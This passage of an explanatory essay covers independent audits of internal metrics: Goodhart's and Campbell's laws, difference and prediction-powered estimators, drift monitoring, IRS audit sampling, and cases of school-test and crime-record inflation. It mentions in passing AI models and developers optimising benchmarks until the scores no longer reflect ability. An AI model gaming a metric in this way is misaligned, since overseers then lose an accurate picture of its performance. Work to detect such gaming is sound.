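# Independent audits as a check on whether internal metrics still match reality

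## How a metric loses touch with what it measures, and what an audit loop does about it

In an independent audit of a metric, someone who does not control the metric measures what it is meant to track, using a method that does not depend on it. Organisations need such audits because they make decisions using numbers they produce about themselves, such as schools' test scores, factories' emissions readings and AI developers' benchmark results. These numbers can keep looking good long after they have stopped matching reality. The auditor compares the new measurement with the metric, and if the two disagree, the organisation fixes the metric or stops using it.

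British governments set targets for emergency room waits, and patients ended up waiting in ambulances, according to the Adam Smith Institute's blog post *Explaining Goodhart's Law*. If the hospital starts timing when the patient comes through the door, nobody records the wait in the ambulance. The average recorded wait falls and the hospital meets its target, even though the patient may wait longer than before. The Institute, a free-market think tank in London, is critical of such targets, and its example shows how this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

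The recorded wait is an **internal metric**, a number that an organisation or AI developer produces about itself and uses to guide its decisions. The **target quantity** is what the metric should track, here the time from arrival at the hospital to treatment. (A government's limit on waiting times is also called a "target", but in a different sense.) **Measurement decay** occurs when the metric matches the target quantity less well over time. Someone standing in the ambulance bay with a stopwatch could take a **reference measurement**, an independent reading to compare with the metric. The hospital would then be the **auditee**, the party whose metric the auditor checks. The **gap** is the metric minus the reference measurement for the same patients.

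### Three routes to decay

Metrics decay through passive drift, through selection and through gaming.

In passive drift, a metric becomes less accurate without anyone manipulating it. The spring in a scale weakens, or a price index still includes goods that people no longer buy. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), a paper on how to design measures that resist abuse, describes this as a common failure, in which people keep applying a measure that was useful before conditions changed.

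Selection can distort a metric by changing which cases it counts. An organisation can leave out hard cases, but people can also drop out on their own. In the New Jersey negative income tax experiment, an American trial of guaranteed incomes, 25.3% of the control group dropped out over three years, against 6.5% of the group on the most generous terms. The American social scientist Donald Campbell judged that difference large enough to create apparent effects that the payments had not caused. Choosing people by their score causes a related problem. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill in the general population, but the best few players among the very tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest of them. A club that recruited on height alone would be using it in the range where it is least informative about skill.

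Gaming means that people, or AI models, optimise the number itself. Suppose a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. Manheim expects the students to ask more of them, including questions that get in the way of learning. The teacher's observation was correct, but the reward makes questions a less reliable sign of learning. AI benchmarks can become less reliable in the same way once developers tune their models towards the test. Gaming can also work through selection, as in the ambulance queue, which responds to a target by keeping patients out of the count for a while.

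Two well-known laws describe what pressure does to a metric. Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, proposed the first at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

The regularities in question linked measures of the money supply to national income. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a measure they could manage in order to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the one with the steadiest past relationship to income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart's later account, published on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), grants that the oil shock and the boom and bust of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.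 The shocks hit all the measures and only some were targets, so this comparison separates the pressure of targeting from drift. The evidence is thin, though, and Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Many people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than the original, in which Goodhart described only a tendency.

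Campbell, who Manheim thinks probably had the idea first, was writing about social indicators such as the unemployment rate. Campbell's law holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell described the supporting evidence as mostly anecdotal. The law goes further than Goodhart's sentence because it also covers damage to the process being measured. In the hospital case, the recorded wait becomes a worse measure, and the service also gets worse because an ambulance crew parked outside with a patient cannot answer another call.

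### Why the metric's own history cannot reveal decay

Suppose that two hospitals report identical figures for a year. The numbers below are invented, and all are average minutes per patient.

| Quarter | Recorded wait (both hospitals) | True wait, hospital A | Gap, A | True wait, hospital B | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 210 | −10 | 210 | −10 |
| 2 | 190 | 200 | −10 | 220 | −30 |
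| 3 | 180 | 190 | −10 | 235 | −55 |
| 4 | 170 | 180 | −10 | 255 | −85 |

Over the year, patients' waits fall by half an hour at hospital A and rise by 45 minutes at hospital B. The recorded series is the same for both, so no one can tell the hospitals apart by analyzing it.

Let M be the metric, T the target quantity and d the distortion between them, so that M = T + d. The hospital's files contain only M, which isn't enough to determine both T and d. An auditor adds a reference measurement R, which has some error e, so that R = T + e. The gap is then M − R = d − e. When e is small, the gap is a good estimate of the distortion. But if the auditor's method shares the metric's fault, for example by also starting the stopwatch at the hospital door, e equals d and the gap is zero, however large the distortion. The auditor therefore needs a method that doesn't share the metric's fault.

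The table also shows the difference between a gap and decay. Hospital A's figure is ten minutes too low in every quarter, so anyone who knows this can correct it by adding ten minutes. Decay is a change in the gap, and detecting it takes at least two audits.

A metric's history can still give grounds for suspicion. For example, a cluster of recorded waits just inside the permitted limit is a good reason to investigate. But it doesn't show the true figure, and a careful manipulator will avoid leaving such a cluster.

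The second reading can be simple. Stafford Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to management. In his 1994 lecture *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, he described advising Julio María Sanguinetti, then president of Uruguay. Sanguinetti had a good book of standard economic indicators. At the back were other figures, including sales of bus tickets and milk, that he asked for every day, which baffled everyone else. Daily electricity consumption persuaded him that people were going back to work. About nine months later, the newspapers, relying on the usual indicators, reported that the government's policies had succeeded.

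The story is an anecdote, and the official indicators in it were late rather than false, but it does show what a separate route can look like. The electricity figure was probably valuable partly because nobody's career depended on it. If ministers had become accountable for it, Campbell's law would have applied to it too.

### The audit loop

An audit loop regularly checks a metric against a second measurement in four steps, all of which are necessary. The auditor draws a sample of cases, measures the target quantity in them independently, and compares the results with the metric. The organisation then corrects or retires the metric, and the cycle starts again.

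The auditor has to choose the sample. If the hospital could choose which mornings someone stood in the ambulance bay, it would be tempted to pick quiet ones, which would bring the metric's selection problem into the audit. An auditor could avoid sampling by timing every patient, but that would mean running a second recording system, at a similar cost to the first and in time with similar opportunities for gaming.

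Without independent measurement, the auditor can only reread the hospital's files. Adding up the log again will catch arithmetic mistakes but won't find the missing minutes, because they were never recorded there. Independence also depends partly on motive. Goodhart observed that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have hit it, and may hold back from intervening when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. The body that set the target can therefore be a poor choice of auditor, as can a firm that the auditee pays. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported falsely low readings.

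The audit and the internal metric have to cover the same cases. If the stopwatch reading comes from one Monday night and the hospital's figure is a monthly average, some of the gap between them will be distortion and some will be there because Monday nights differ from the rest of the month. The auditor cannot tell how much of the gap comes from each.

Correction is the step organisations most easily neglect. Without it, managers know about the gap between the metric and reality but keep basing decisions on the faulty metric. Campbell complained that Americans lose interest in evaluating a policy once they have adopted it, and that administrators resist evaluation because judging the programme also means judging the agency and its directors. Manheim also points to research on "strategy surrogation", in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and treat it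 as the goal itself. Managers who mistake the metric for the truth have no reason to act on a gap.

The right correction depends on the gap. Hospital A can add ten minutes to its figure, but Hospital B has to change its definition so that the clock starts when the ambulance pulls in. The new definition should make the figure match actual waits for a time, though staff under the same pressure may find somewhere else for patients to wait uncounted. If the gap reopens after every correction, the hospital may need to drop the metric, or at least stop using it to reward or punish people.

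### Beer's Three Star channel

Beer had built a channel of this sort into a general theory of organisation well before the Uruguay lecture. This theory, the viable system model, grew out of his work in the steel industry in the early 1950s and sets out five functions that any organisation needs to survive on its own. System One consists of the units that do the work. System Three manages those units as a whole, sending instructions down and receiving reports back. Three Star is an extra line from System Three straight into the operations. In *The Viable System Model*, another of the 1994 lectures, Beer explained that System Three uses this line to summon audits, whether of finances, staff management or electric motors. In the working notes to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), he describes Three Star as a "sporadic" and "high-variety" intervention in actual operations, and names audit as a typical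 use.

"Variety" is the number of different states a system can be in. A busy emergency department has far more variety than its monthly average wait. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that a regulator can limit the variety of outcomes only if it has enough variety of its own. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989), a paper with the same title as the lecture, applies this to people who ask for a simple control system that cannot go wrong. It concludes that such systems "cannot go right". A manager who sees only summary reports has a system of this kind. Three Star restores some of the missing detail, including what the people writing the reports would prefer to leave out. Beer recalled often finding problems that staff had deliberately hidden out of embarrassment or self-interest.

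Beer's notes describe the audit as sporadic, and Espejo and Gill give most of the reasoning for this in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*. (Raúl Espejo had worked with Beer on the model's largest application, in Chile from 1971 to 1973.) Reports from a unit tend to carry the biases of the people who write them, so senior managers need another source that bypasses the unit's own management. Espejo and Gill want this check to be irregular so that nobody can anticipate it, probably because a unit that knows the date can prepare for it. Critics of the New Jersey experiment had a similar worry about its families, who knew that the public was watching and may have worked harder because of it.

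Espejo and Gill also want the checks to be infrequent, because they think constant inspection undermines the unit manager's authority and the trust placed in that manager. Ashby's argument suggests another reason: senior managers cannot follow every operation in full detail all the time, so they can look closely only now and then. Everyone should know that the checks take place, even if nobody knows when.

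The arguments for irregular timing and for low frequency are both made from principle, without data on how often audits are needed. Irregular timing protects the accuracy of the reading, while auditing less often helps preserve relations with the unit's managers but lets any decay go unnoticed for longer.

### Accuracy and compliance

Much of what organisations call auditing is compliance auditing, which has a different purpose. It checks whether people followed the prescribed procedure. In the hospital, the auditor would check that staff started the clock at the door as the rules require, filled in every form and kept the records for the proper time. Hospital B could pass with no findings while its patients waited 85 minutes longer than its figures showed, and another hospital could fail for missing signatures even though its recorded waits were accurate.

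Compliance audits are often cheaper than taking a fresh measurement, and some procedures exist to keep a number accurate. But good procedure is weak evidence that the number is right, as Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote counts and census figures suggests. Voting there was surrounded by elaborate precautions, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. An auditor who graded the two on procedure would have preferred the vote count. People in the region trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until then made little use of the census.

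## Measuring the gap from a small sample

An independent measurement usually costs far more than the metric it tests, so auditors can afford only a few. Those few are often enough to estimate how far off the metric is on average. The auditor then subtracts that average error from the metric's figure for all the cases. Statisticians call this the **difference estimator**.

Suppose an automated checker passes 92% of 100,000 cases, which could be factory parts, benefit claims or a chatbot's answers. Auditors pick 400 cases at random and re-check them by a better method. They find 40 false passes, which the checker should have failed, and 4 false fails. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the gap for each case is the checker's score minus the auditors' score, which is 1 for each false pass, −1 for each false fail and 0 for the other 356 cases. The mean gap is (40 − 4) / 400 = 0.09, or 9 percentage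 points.

corrected value = metric over all cases − mean gap in the random sample = 92% − 9 points = 83%

A different 400 cases would have given a slightly different estimate, and the standard error measures how much these estimates typically vary. The variance of the gap is 44/400 − 0.09² = 0.102, so its standard deviation is 0.32. Dividing that by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 0.016, or 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true pass rate is probably between 80% and 86%.

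The auditors could have ignored the metric and reported the pass rate among their 400 cases. That estimate would also be about 83%, but its standard error would be 1.9 points. They would have needed about 550 checks to bring it down to 1.6. The metric helps even though it is 9 points too high, because subtracting the estimated gap removes any constant error. If a hospital's clock started exactly ten minutes late for every patient, for example, timing one patient would be enough to correct it. The estimate becomes less precise as the gap varies more from case to case.

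The size of the population hardly affects the precision of the estimate. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives the variance of the estimate as (1 − n/N) × S²/n, where n is the number of checks, N the number of cases and S² the variance of the gap. With 400 checks and 100,000 cases, the factor in brackets is 0.996, so 400 checks would be almost as precise for ten million cases. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks, and a margin of one point either way would take about 3,900. Detecting decay between two audits is harder than measuring the gap once, because both audits have sampling error. With 400 checks in each, the gap has to change by about 4.4 points before auditors can rule out chance with 95% confidence.

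The correction fixes the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. About 10,000 of the 100,000 cases are probably false passes, and the auditors have found only 40 of them. Errors can also cancel out: with 40 false passes and 40 false fails, the gap would be zero even though the checker was wrong on one in five sampled cases. Auditors should therefore report both counts.

Applying a single correction to every group can distort comparisons between them. Suppose the checker overrates one supplier by 14 points and another by 4. Subtracting the average of 9 from both leaves the comparison between them 10 points wrong. Mozer derives this bias for experiments in which a model scores work from treated and untreated groups, and finds that more checks don't reduce it. The auditors have to estimate the gap separately for each group, which leaves fewer checks for each estimate.

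### When faults are rare

The estimator's main weakness, which accountants ran into decades ago, appears when errors are rare. In an audit, the metric is the amount in a company's books and the reference measurement is the amount the auditor finds to be correct. Most entries in a ledger are right. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a National Academies review of the field, describes a study of 55 sets of customer debts in which the median share of wrong entries was 2.4%. A random sample of 100 entries from a ledger with that error rate would contain about two errors, and some samples would contain none. In a sample without errors, every gap is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the formula wrongly implies that the books are certainly correct.

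In 1975 Neter and Loebbecke tested how often such intervals contain the true total, using populations built from real audit data. They drew 600 samples of 100 items from each population. When 0.5% of the items were wrong, intervals meant to contain the true total 95.4% of the time did so only about 31% of the time in two of the populations. When 30% of the items were wrong, they did so about 96% of the time in those two populations. Larger samples help only slowly. In a later simulation by Frost and Tamura, with 400 checks and 1% of items overstated, the true error exceeded the interval's upper limit 22% of the time, against an intended 2.5%. The interval in the worked example, which has 44 errors in 400 checks, is much more reliable.

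For rare faults, auditors can use a simpler calculation. If a share p of all cases is faulty, the chance that n random checks find no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. So if 300 random checks find no fault, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is at most about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the general "rule of three", which sets the upper limit at 3/n after n clean checks, provided n is above 30. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

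Ruling out a fault rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean checks. A single fault among 300 checks raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Auditors who want more than 95% confidence can use the general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 99% confidence, for example, takes about 460 clean checks. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If auditors notice only half of them, 300 clean checks rule out only fault rates above about 2%.

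Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, and Frederick Stephan of Princeton had developed a version for money by 1963. Their method samples dollars instead of ledger entries, so a $10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. If 300 randomly chosen dollars all belong to correct entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that overstatement is no more than about 1% of the total. This holds only if no entry is overstated by more than its full value.

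### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 a group of researchers at Berkeley brought the difference estimator into machine learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, started from a common problem in science: a model can predict an outcome cheaply for a huge number of cases, while laboratory or field measurements exist for only a few. Scientists who treat the predictions as data inherit the model's biases, and those who ignore the predictions throw away useful information. The method combines the two sources. Let f be the model's prediction and Y the true outcome. Then, for an average:

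estimate = mean of f over the N unmeasured cases − mean of (f − Y) over the n measured cases

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

The gap is f − Y. In the worked example, N is 100,000, so the term containing N is tiny and the standard error is again 1.6 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their estimator for the mean is the difference estimator, which Mozer traces to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. The newer work extends the approach to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and allows predictions from any model, however opaque.

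The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves this from the fact that the expected value of the model's prediction, f, plus the expected value of its error, Y − f, equals the expected value of the true answer, Y. A poor model widens the interval without shifting its centre. The paper also gives a version for surveys that weight some respondents more than others.

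The guarantee depends on how the auditors obtain the sample and the predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions. The measured cases must come from the same population as the rest, which in practice means choosing them at random. The model's developers must not have trained it on those cases. The model's inputs must be available for every case.

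Song and colleagues tested what happens when these conditions fail, using 46,418 housing records. In one test, they trained the prediction model partly on the same records they then used to correct it. The model fitted those records unusually well, so its errors looked smaller than they were. With 1,000 measured records and only 1,000 separate training records, the 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time for most of the quantities they estimated. When they kept the two sets apart, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time. An AI developer makes the same mistake by tuning an automated grader on last quarter's audit cases and then measuring its gap on those cases.

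In another test, expensive homes were made two to ten times as likely to enter the measured sample. Every method gave biased answers, including the simple one that uses only the measured homes. Auditors cannot rely on a formula to correct a sample that the auditee has steered towards its better cases.

A weak metric can also make the estimate less precise than the auditors' readings alone. Song and colleagues show that, when the auditors check only a small share of cases, the plain estimator is more precise than the readings alone only if the variance of f is less than twice its covariance with Y. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic scores for text, notes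 that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.77, but using it barely changes the standard error.

However, auditors have to estimate λ from the same few checks they use to estimate the average. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for bell-shaped data, PPI++ beats the auditors' readings alone only if the correlation between metric and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. That threshold is 0.05 with 400 checks, which almost any useful metric will reach, and 0.24 with 20 checks. The paper also finds that estimating λ and the average from the same cases introduces some bias and tends to make intervals too narrow. For a similar reason, an IRS directive permits the difference estimator outright but accepts regression estimators,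 the family to which PPI++ belongs, only where the user can show that the bias is negligible.

For most audits of a single rate, the plain difference estimator on a few hundred random checks is hard to improve on. Auditors planning something more complex can calculate the sample size they need with the software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

### Watching the gap over time

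Suppose the auditors repeat their 400 checks every month, though the right interval depends on how fast the metric decays. The gap has been steady at 9 points, and each month's estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. The auditors need a rule for deciding when a higher estimate means that the gap has grown.

The oldest rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced for factory production in the 1920s. The auditors plot each month's gap and investigate if it is more than three standard errors from normal, which here means below 4.2 points or above 13.8. If nothing changes, chance alone sets off an alarm about once in 370 audits. The chart catches large jumps quickly but is slow to catch small ones. If the gap rises to 10.6 points and stays there, each audit has about a 2% chance of raising the alarm, and the average wait is 44 months.

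A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small excesses. Each month the auditors subtract 9.8 from the gap and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it turns negative. They raise the alarm when the total passes 8. While the gap is at 9, the total tends to fall back to zero. Once the gap is at 10.6, the total grows by an average of 0.8 a month, and the alarm comes after about ten months. If the auditors keep a matching total to catch falls in the gap, false alarms come about once in 465 audits. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6.4 cuts the delay to a little over eight months, but false alarms then come about once in 168 audits. Every detection rule involves this trade-off. The figures also assume that the auditors know the normal gap exactly, which they don't after only a few audits.

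Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 20 independent uses have a 64% chance of producing at least one. More generally, Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who keeps applying a fixed-sample test to an endless stream of data will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable.

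Anytime-valid tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, so auditors can look at the result after every case and stop whenever they like. Auditors can build such a test as a series of bets. They start with an imaginary stake of 1 and keep betting, at fair odds, that the metric has got worse. If it hasn't, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so raising the alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) traces the mathematics to an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. These tests require stronger evidence than a single planned check would, which delays the alarm.

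Adding model-generated labels to the true ones can recover some of that time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that receives one true label and 15 model-generated labels at each step. It raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the system's average error rate since launch exceeds the starting rate by more than a set tolerance. In a test on increasingly noisy images, that average crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a version with only the true labels did so at about step 800. In a test on a question-answering model, the average crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the version with only the true labels did so at about step 530.

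The savings are modest, and in these experiments Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many auditors would find too high. The quality of the model-generated labels also mattered. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 450 on average with the best labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) reports a much larger speed-up over using true labels alone, in a simulation that gradually corrupted the data.

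*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that applies similar monitoring to batches of data, such as an AI system's weekly traffic, with a few human labels in each batch. Its limit on false alarms holds no matter how many batches the user checks, but only if each batch has enough human labels for the bell-curve approximation to be accurate.

Some monitors use no true labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) adapts control-chart methods to very large datasets in which the true outcomes arrive late. These monitors can give an early warning but can't measure the gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that label-free methods rely on hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's accuracy. In their image test, the label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

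An alarm doesn't identify the cause. If an automated grader's scores fall, the system may have got worse or the grader may have changed, and *Who Drifted* uses human labels to tell the two apart. Small, local changes are harder to catch. Farran's monitor took much longer to detect changes that affected only some kinds of input.

### Random and targeted checks

Auditors often prefer to look where they expect trouble. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does this in its operational audits, which target returns that look suspicious to collect unpaid tax. Its National Research Program instead audits a random sample, drawn separately within groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), who worked with the agency, report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the program covers about 15,000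 returns a year.

The average taxpayer's underpayment can be estimated from the random sample but not from targeted audits, because the IRS chose those returns for looking suspicious. The research auditors who examine the sample still miss some underpayment, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS makes a statistical adjustment for it. The IRS most recently estimated that taxpayers paid about 85% of what they owed on time in 2014–2016, and the IRS projected a shortfall of $688 billion for 2021.

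Random audits also keep the targeting accurate. Since 1969 the IRS has used them to update the formulas that score tax returns for their likelihood of error, as GAO explained in 1996. In 1993 GAO warned that the IRS's plan to cut one round from 54,000 returns to 26,000 would make detailed estimates less precise. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1995) found that the existing data were old and that, as far as it knew, no other source would let the agency build new formulas. The formulas for individuals still came from 1988 returns, and the IRS had stopped using scores for partnerships and some small companies because the underlying audits were too old. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* says the agency relied on its 1988 sample for 14 years. A 2003 GAO report, also titled *Tax Administration*, describes the replacement, a review of about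 47,000 random returns for 2001. The IRS no longer trusted some of its old scores, but this history doesn't show how much accuracy they had lost.

The results of targeted audits are a poor guide to whether the targeting still works. The IRS judges one of its selection systems mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra tax. That rate covers only the returns the system selected, so it can stay low while a new kind of evasion spreads among the rest. GAO found that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer doesn't reply to its letters, which makes the targeting look more successful than it is. GAO also reported in 2024 that some of the system's risk scores had not changed since 2001.

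Henderson and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two kinds of audit by replaying the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each simulated agency could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and chose at random for the first two years while it waited for results. The researchers ran each selection method 20 times. The table shows how much tax each method found over the whole period and how accurately it estimated average underpayment.

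| How the agency chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted, with a 10% random share | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Lottery weighted towards risk | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

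Targeting every audit found more than three times as much tax as random selection with the same number of audits. It also bothered fewer honest taxpayers, and critics object to the burden random audits put on them. But its estimate of average underpayment was off by 16%. The agency used a statistical model to fill in the returns it hadn't audited, but that model was trained mostly on returns that looked bad. Giving a tenth of the audits to random selection cut the bias to 6% and cost about 5% of the revenue.

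The weighted lottery gives risky returns a better chance of selection but leaves every return some chance. Because the agency knows those chances, it can correct for them by counting a return with a 1-in-10 chance ten times and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance a thousand times. The estimate is then right on average, but it varies widely from run to run because a few unlikely picks count so heavily. An agency that needs one dependable figure each year may reasonably accept some bias to avoid that variation.

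In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) suggested feeding audit results into the AI models the IRS uses to choose cases. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits to the training data helped. But without some random audits too, the models would learn little about returns they already score as safe.

Statisticians have also brought weighted selection into prediction-powered inference. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès check more cases where the model is unsure and rely on its predictions where it is confident. They reached the same accuracy as non-adaptive methods with far fewer checks. The gain depends on how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that a poor match makes the estimates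 noisy and the intervals wide. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès try to reduce this problem by learning from the data how far to trust the uncertainty scores.

It isn't clear that this added complexity is worthwhile for estimating a simple average. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) tested a more adaptive method on eight datasets. It beat an earlier sequential method in the vast majority of settings, but comparisons with simpler approaches, including uniform random sampling, showed that adapting can hurt as well as help. *Who Drifted* cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that, for estimating an average with very large samples, choosing cases adaptively by uncertainty does no better than a fixed budget. The uncertainty scores also often come from the model being audited and may have decayed along with it, a problem that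 random sampling avoids because it doesn't use them.

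## What independent checks have found in schools, health, policing and pollution data

The calculations above treat the auditors' reading as the truth, but a gap between it and the metric can come from gaming, careless record-keeping, a difference in definition or an error in the auditors' own measurement. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which of these caused it, though changes in the gap are more informative. A gap caused by gaming should grow when a government starts paying for results and shrink when it makes cheating harder, whereas one caused by a difference in definition should stay much the same.

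### Asking the same questions again

An auditor can avoid most of the problem of definition by repeating the official measurement exactly. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, did this in Madhya Pradesh, India. Since 2011 the state has tested every government-school pupil in grades 1 to 8 each year, about six to seven million children. Teachers supervise and mark the tests in their own schools. In 283 schools, the researchers retested the same pupils without warning a month after the January 2017 test, using multiple-choice questions from it. Their own staff supervised and marked the retest.

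Pupils answered 25% of the maths questions correctly in the retest, compared with 64% in the official records. In Hindi the figures were 38% and 72%. Only about half the pupils were at school on the day of the retest, while nearly all attend the official test. The absent pupils didn't know about the retest, so they couldn't have been avoiding it. They tended to be slightly weaker, so the gap would probably be a little larger if all the pupils had taken the retest.

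That still doesn't prove cheating, because pupils might have tried less hard in a test that didn't count, or forgotten what they had crammed for the official one. Singh and Berg therefore sent observers, again without warning, to 51 classrooms during official tests. Pupils were copying in 50 of them, and in 20 the teacher left the room for at least part of the test. Teachers commonly gave hints or helped pupils replace wrong answers with right ones. The schools weren't a random sample, but the observers' presence should have reduced cheating.

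For Grade 8, the state had introduced several versions of the question paper, which makes copying harder, and had sent the answers to another school for marking. The maths gap was about 54 percentage points in Grade 7 and roughly half that in Grade 8. The Hindi gap was about 36 points in Grades 6 and 7 and 9 points in Grade 8. Comparing grades within the same school gave the same result. Low effort or forgetting could explain this only if both affected scores much less in Grade 8 than in Grade 7, which is hard to believe. So copying and generous marking probably account for at least half of the maths gap and three-quarters of the Hindi gap. The rest could be cheating that continued under the new rules or a real difference in effort.

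The official answers were also a poor guide to what a pupil knew. Pupils who had officially answered a maths question correctly were only 4 percentage points more likely than others to get it right in the retest, except in Grade 8, where the difference was about 13 points.

Nobody's pay or promotion formally depended on these scores, so a metric can become very inaccurate even when no reward is attached to it. Singh and Berg suggest that teachers inflated results to avoid trouble. One teacher told them that reporting low grades would bring "someone here from the administration with a stick".

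The police inspectorate for England and Wales took a similar approach to crime figures in 2014. Inspectors reviewed reports from the public, used the official counting rules to decide which ones the police should have recorded as crimes, and found that forces had left out about 19% of those crimes. Because the inspectors applied the police's own rules, different definitions can't explain the gap. They blamed much of it on weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, so even a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone intended to deceive. The method can't detect crimes that nobody reported, and estimating those requires a survey that asks people whether they have been victims.

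### A parallel test with nothing riding on it

In the 1990s, Texas used its official test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to help decide who graduated from high school and to help evaluate teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a study from the American research institute RAND, compared the gains with Texan results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country.

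The gains below are in standard deviations, which puts different tests on a common scale. For comparison, pupils in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 higher in reading than those in large ones. Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores for Texan fourth-graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the racial group. On the national NAEP test they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and scores were rising nationally too. The gap between black and white pupils also differed between the tests. In 1998 the average black fourth-grader was one standard deviation behind the average white one in reading on NAEP, and that gap had grown slightly since 1994. On the state test it was about half as large and shrinking.

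Scores on a low-stakes test such as NAEP resist inflation because nobody gains much by raising them. NAEP gives no results for individual pupils, schools or districts, so a teacher who coached a class for it would have no score to show for it. Coaching would also be difficult because each pupil answers only a sample of a large pool of questions, in several formats, and trained consultants give the test instead of the class teacher. In Texas, by contrast, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and the state published each year's questions, which were much like the next year's.

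Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, so Klein and colleagues compared gains instead of levels. If effort is equally low every year, it lowers each year's score by a similar amount and has little effect on the gain.

The difference in content is harder to deal with. The state test followed the Texas curriculum, so pupils might have improved at the material taught in Texas without improving much at what NAEP tested. Klein and colleagues accept that the divergence doesn't prove NAEP right, but they doubt that "reading" and "math" could mean something so different in Texas. They think the most likely cause is that schools spent a lot of class time practising for the state test, though they say they don't know. Earlier work by Daniel Koretz and others had found inflated scores elsewhere in the country.

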